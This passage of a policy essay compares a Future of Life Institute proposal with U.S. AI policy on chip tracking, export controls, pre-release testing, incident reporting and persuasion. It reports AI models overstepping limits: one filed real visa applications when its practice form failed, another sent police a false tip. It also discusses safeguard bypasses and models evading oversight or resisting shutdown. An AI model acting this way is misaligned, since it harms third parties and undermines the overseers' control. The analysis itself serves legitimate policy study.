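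The plan includes no measure for switching chips off. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out that location checks also miss rented chips. A Chinese company can rent time on a cluster in Malaysia, and the checks will find nothing wrong because every chip is where it should be. Van Beek's geographic limits wouldn't prevent this either.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, initially planned a bill similar to FLI's scheme. He told Reuters in 2025 that it would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, focused on tracking. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

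Since then, the argument has largely been about whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its later conduct makes the claim easy to believe.

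On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and supplies records for BIS audits. The requirement helps with customers who have something to lose, but a smuggler who never signs up as a cloud company will not install the tool.

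The Chip Security Act is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, though Congress has not yet voted on the final package. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it, along with two other chip measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and would address remote rental. The other would restrict chip-making equipment. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

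How much the Chip Security Act achieves will depend on the Commerce Department. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and lets it choose among options that include location signals and periodic audits. Rehman (2026) argued in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should be random, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. In the Johor example, location signals could reveal the missing 500 chips as soon as they came online in Shanghai, whereas an audit might find the gap months later, but neither would stop the chips from running. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would come much closer to what FLI asked for, by requiring a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before each one could connect.

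### Electricity in exchange for security

Van Beek's fifth recommendation was to require AI companies with privileged access to the electricity grid to show that they had protected themselves against foreign theft. BIS would set the security measures and the Department of Energy would enforce them. AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity, and Van Beek expected Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, to give them an unprecedented supply. They would have a strong incentive to comply, because losing power would idle data centres that cost billions.

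The argument for the measure switches between two separate dangers, though. The heading is about theft from AI companies, but the first paragraph is about AI systems that help run the grid, which foreign hackers might use to cause blackouts, and the discussion of Stargate returns to the companies. Even if OpenAI guarded its weights perfectly, a regional utility could still run badly protected AI software, and a condition on OpenAI's power supply would do nothing about that. Van Beek also left "privileged" access undefined, and a developer could avoid at least part of the condition by generating its own electricity.

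The White House offered the electricity without the condition. It wanted to keep existing power stations open, carry more power on existing lines, connect new sources quickly and open federal land to data centres. Its security rule for this construction was to keep out hardware and software from foreign adversaries. It told the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI to work with developers on protecting their technology from theft by hackers and disloyal insiders, but set no minimum standard. It dealt with AI in power grids separately, through government guidance and a new centre where infrastructure operators would share information about threats.

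The plan's toughest security language was for military and intelligence data centres. It called for new technical standards that would require them to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". But commercial developers hold the weights those attackers would most like to steal. If a later administration applied the standards to companies, they could give FLI's grid condition the detail it lacks.

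### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

After more than a year of opposing export controls on AI models, the administration imposed one on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a specific export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department regularly uses such letters to block chip sales to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States.

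Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block Mythos's hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass behind the order was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

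The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown explained that the department had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The letter also counted remote use of a model as an export, although three opinions that BIS published between 2009 and 2014 suggested otherwise. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

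On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, sent some routine coding work to an older model. It also promised the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

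The order resembled FLI's proposal in that the department required a licence for a frontier model because of what it could do in a cyberattack, one of the grounds Van Beek had listed. The procedure was very different, because Van Beek wanted technical experts to set thresholds for the whole industry, whereas Lutnick acted against one company in a letter that the government did not publish. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

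FLI also aimed its controls at adversaries, while the order shut out citizens of America's closest allies. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that Dean Ball called it "simply cartoonish" that an administration that favours selling advanced chips to China would keep its best models from the British. Kahn also quoted the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who had less sympathy for Anthropic. He said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it, but added that attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed.

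The episode strengthens FLI's case on open weights. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights on computers it controlled. If Mythos 5 had been an open-weight model, people abroad could have kept using their copies despite the letter. The order also exposed a gap in Van Beek's proposal, which did not cover remote users or foreign employees. The first company with a RESTRICT model might have to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did, unless the rules gave it a workable way to check users' nationality.

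## Government oversight, competition, persuasion and jobs

Officials need to know which models are dangerous before they can restrict them. Three of FLI's seven remaining recommendations would help them find out, through closer contact with AI companies, compulsory incident reports and a channel for whistleblowers. The other four deal with market power, manipulation, religion and jobs.

### What officials can see

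Van Beek wanted officials to talk regularly with AI laboratories, and he wanted the government to hire more people who understand the technology. He suggested an office in the National Security Council to monitor superintelligence, and asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and companies to prepare joint emergency procedures. It was one of his milder requests, since it would not have required any company to disclose anything.

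The White House gave much of this work to CAISI, which was to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers and recruit leading researchers. It also told the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, but officials would depend on what American companies chose to show them about their own projects.

Voluntary testing has advantages. A willing developer can give evaluators its internal test results, help from the engineers who built the model, and a version of the model without safeguards, all of which officials would struggle to obtain by compulsion. The two sides can revise an agreement in weeks, while a test written into law may be out of date before it takes effect. CAISI could also start without waiting for Congress. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to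 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

FLI objects that companies have the least reason to cooperate when cooperation matters most. A developer that finds something alarming a week before a big release could lose a lot of money by sharing it, and one that never signed an agreement doesn't have to share anything. "'Just trust the companies' has never been a viable policy," Aguirre said in a Future of Life Institute statement in June 2026.

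CAISI's ability to provide oversight has also weakened. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. FLI itself proposed an office in the White House, so it can hardly object to White House involvement as such. But evaluators may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results to people who want a model released, and outsiders can't check unpublished results.

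### The June 2026 order on pre-release review

For a few weeks in spring 2026, the administration seemed ready to go much further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system for AI like the one for new medicines, but the technology industry and others in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

On 2 June, Trump signed a lighter order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry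 wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it creates no compulsory licence. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to help build a biological weapon or evade its operators.

Aguirre called for compulsory review of the most powerful systems before release and for the government to be able to block any that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Without that power, officials who discovered during a review that a model could cripple hospitals could only ask its developer to wait. The case against a veto is that cautious officials would delay useful products, because the public would blame them for allowing a disaster but would rarely notice a delay. A veto would also give an administration leverage over companies it disliked.

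Just Security argued that the president could not create compulsory licensing alone, because it needs either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a bill that would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

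Export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed ten days after the order, made it harder to believe that participation was voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing system, and noted that OpenAI now appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank well to the foundation's left, reached a similar conclusion.

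The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it from the public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, as Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, so it leaves out open models, which a developer cannot withdraw if testers find a problem late. FLI wanted the government to have the power to block releases, and it may now have something close to that in practice. But companies that were not at the meeting cannot tell whether the rules apply to them, and the public cannot check that officials apply them evenly.

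### Reporting incidents

Van Beek proposed that NIST make several kinds of incidents reportable, including break-ins to AI systems or training data, exploitable flaws in models, cyber threats that AI creates or amplifies, and incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Companies would report critical incidents within 72 hours through a secure website, describing what happened, which systems it affected and how they were responding. He did not say who would punish companies that failed to report, and NIST has no power to issue fines.

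The Action Plan called for NIST to work with industry on standards for incident-response teams and for agencies to add AI to their emergency playbooks. It encouraged "responsible sharing" of information about vulnerabilities but imposed no duty on developers.

An episode at Anthropic shows why the definition of an incident matters. During a test, the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Van Beek's list might not have required it to, because nobody had hacked the model and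 no infrastructure had failed. The list is oddly weak on the danger FLI fears most, an AI system that exceeds its instructions on its own.

The administration responded quickly. On 29 September, the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days later, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It sounded more like a regulator than a partner when it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

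NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency then published voluntary guidance with a better definition than Van Beek's. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is harmed. If an attacker directed the agent, the event is a cybersecurity matter instead. The guidance also covers near-misses, which can reveal a recurring weakness before it causes harm.

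Binding reporting duties have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so twenty unfinished visa forms would almost certainly not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets the same 72-hour deadline that Van Beek proposed.

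The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described Trump's December 2025 order as an attempt to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state regulation. That order also raised the possibility of a national reporting standard, which the June order did not address.

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, has proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would create a national reporting duty. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models it covers. Their developers would have seven days to report attempts by the models to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They would also have to report dangers they escaped only by luck. Penalties could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

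Moran's bill also covers models that show "when unprompted" that they can greatly speed up AI research. METR found something close to this at Anthropic, but a company whose staff direct the models could argue that the clause does not apply. The visa applications are another borderline case. The bill excludes behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, and Anthropic's test was not meant to provoke this, but lawyers could dispute whether the model was trying to evade anything.

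| Scheme | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Van Beek's proposal | 72 hours for critical incidents | Recommendation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | White House demand |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, less if harm is imminent | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Bill |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |

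Short reporting deadlines help less than they appear to. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so a deadline that starts at discovery would have saved a few days at most. A duty to monitor models and keep tamper-resistant records would help more.

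Companies also need a reason to be frank because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Moran would stop courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, but let them use evidence they find independently. This is generous to developers, but probably worth it if the reports are honest. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor.

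### Whistleblowers

Reporting rules do little if managers act as though an incident never happened. Van Beek therefore wanted the president's AI adviser to work with Congress on a confidential reporting channel that would let employees remain anonymous and protect them from retaliation. He said the programme should give people an incentive to come forward, but he did not say whether it should pay them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud.

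The best reason for a special whistleblower programme for AI is that existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a system that might escape control is not in itself illegal. Employers may object that staff will raise false alarms or leak trade secrets. A secure government channel reduces the risk of leaks, since a worried engineer who has no official place to report may go to a journalist.

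The Action Plan has no whistleblower programme and mentions company insiders mainly as a security threat. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who warn of catastrophic risks.

### Competition

Van Beek asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to keep a few large companies from dominating AI. He relied on a January 2025 FTC staff report about the multibillion-dollar partnerships between cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company that funds a developer, rents it computers and sells competing products has several ways to disadvantage rivals. Van Beek wanted tougher merger reviews, more openness about partnerships and advance notice of AI acquisitions and investments.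 He cited an earlier FTC finding that, over nearly a decade, five technology companies did not report 94 acquisitions that were above the reporting threshold, though exemptions may have covered some of them.

Van Beek also claimed that consolidation makes an out-of-control AI more likely, without explaining how. It is at least as plausible that consolidation reduces the risk, because officials can watch three developers more easily than thirty, and fierce competition gives each company a reason to cut short its safety tests. Antitrust law could also obstruct FLI's wider aims, because rivals who agreed to slow down together might face a collusion case. Van Beek did not request an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, which FLI needs if it wants both competition and restraint.

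The White House's Action Plan instead called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation", and of all the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order concerned consumer protection, so cancelling it did not weaken merger control.

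The plan contains no antitrust programme for AI. Its support for cheaper computing power and open models could let more start-ups enter the market, but would not stop a dominant company from buying the successful ones.

### Persuasion

Van Beek wanted the FTC to investigate AI systems capable of superhuman persuasion and Congress to authorise penalties for companies that build or deploy them. He also wanted the systems eventually banned. He cited Altman's prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence. If so, voters and consumers could encounter such systems years before anyone builds AGI.

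"Superhuman" is hard to define. It could mean better than an average person, better than the best trial lawyer, or no better than a good canvasser but able to hold ten million conversations at once. Whether a model qualifies may also depend on the audience and the subject. Van Beek would ban any model capable of persuading this well, whether it persuades people to quit smoking or to hand over their savings.

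*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the subject, covering nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position, and the researchers compared participants' agreement, measured on a 100-point scale, with a control group's. The model they had optimised for persuasion shifted opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

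Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also made the models' claims less accurate. In the conversations the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

A 16-point shift is large for a short conversation, but the study did not compare the models with human campaigners, so it doesn't show whether they were superhumanly persuasive. Participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters would not do. Special training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Of the findings, this is the hardest for a ban to address, because a rule aimed at the biggest developers would miss a campaign that trained its own model.

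The First Amendment is a further obstacle because it protects attempts to change people's minds, especially about politics. A law against arguments that are too persuasive would let officials decide which arguments to ban. Courts allow much more regulation of fraud and deceptive advertising. Since the most persuasive models were also less accurate, enforcing the rules on deception might address a good part of the danger without defining "superhuman". Those rules would not cover a model that persuades people with true but carefully selected facts.

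In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The inquiry covers part of what Van Beek wanted investigated, but not political persuasion.

The Action Plan addressed ideological bias instead. Under the plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective, CAISI would check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and NIST would remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks. These measures don't address persuasion, because even a perfectly neutral model can be used to argue for whichever side its user picks, as the models in the experiment were.

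### The religious council

Van Beek proposed a council of religious representatives, led jointly by the White House Faith Office and OSTP, to advise on ethical guidelines for AI. He argued that religious groups have long experience of moral questions and that many families trust them. He also asked the administration to guard against anti-religious bias in AI systems. The council might have included people whom technology companies rarely consult, but its advice would not have been binding, and Van Beek did not say how it would resolve disagreements between faiths or represent nonreligious Americans. The Action Plan did not adopt the idea. FLI has remained interested in religion and published an essay on AI and Protestant thought in September 2026.

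### Jobs

FLI and the White House came closest to agreement on measuring job losses. Van Beek expected AGI to eliminate whole categories of jobs, whereas earlier AI had taken over particular tasks. He wanted the Secretary of Labor to report regularly on AI's effects in each state, list the sectors most at risk and identify states that needed urgent help. He asked for a plan to "track and mitigate" the damage but didn't describe any measures to mitigate it.

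The Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to publish recurring analyses and plan for different levels of disruption. Federal statistical agencies would study hiring, displacement and wages using data they already collect. The White House also proposed money for rapid retraining, which Van Beek had not requested. The plan did not require a breakdown by state or set a deadline or budget for the hub. The White House was more confident than FLI about the outcome, promising that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it.

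State figures would be useful because national averages can hide local job losses. If AI eliminated 4,000 call-centre jobs in South Dakota, the national unemployment rate would not visibly change, but the state would lose nearly 1% of its jobs. Governors could use state figures to direct retraining money.

Both proposals face the same difficulty. Payroll data show how many jobs disappeared but not why. The call centre might have bought an AI system, moved the work to Manila or lost its main client. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but a company can use AI and cut staff for unrelated reasons. In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. These reports would supply the missing information if employers answered honestly, but some would rather blame the economy than admit to replacing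 people, and others might cite AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look modern. The hub would need to check their answers against what happens to similar jobs at companies that have not adopted AI.
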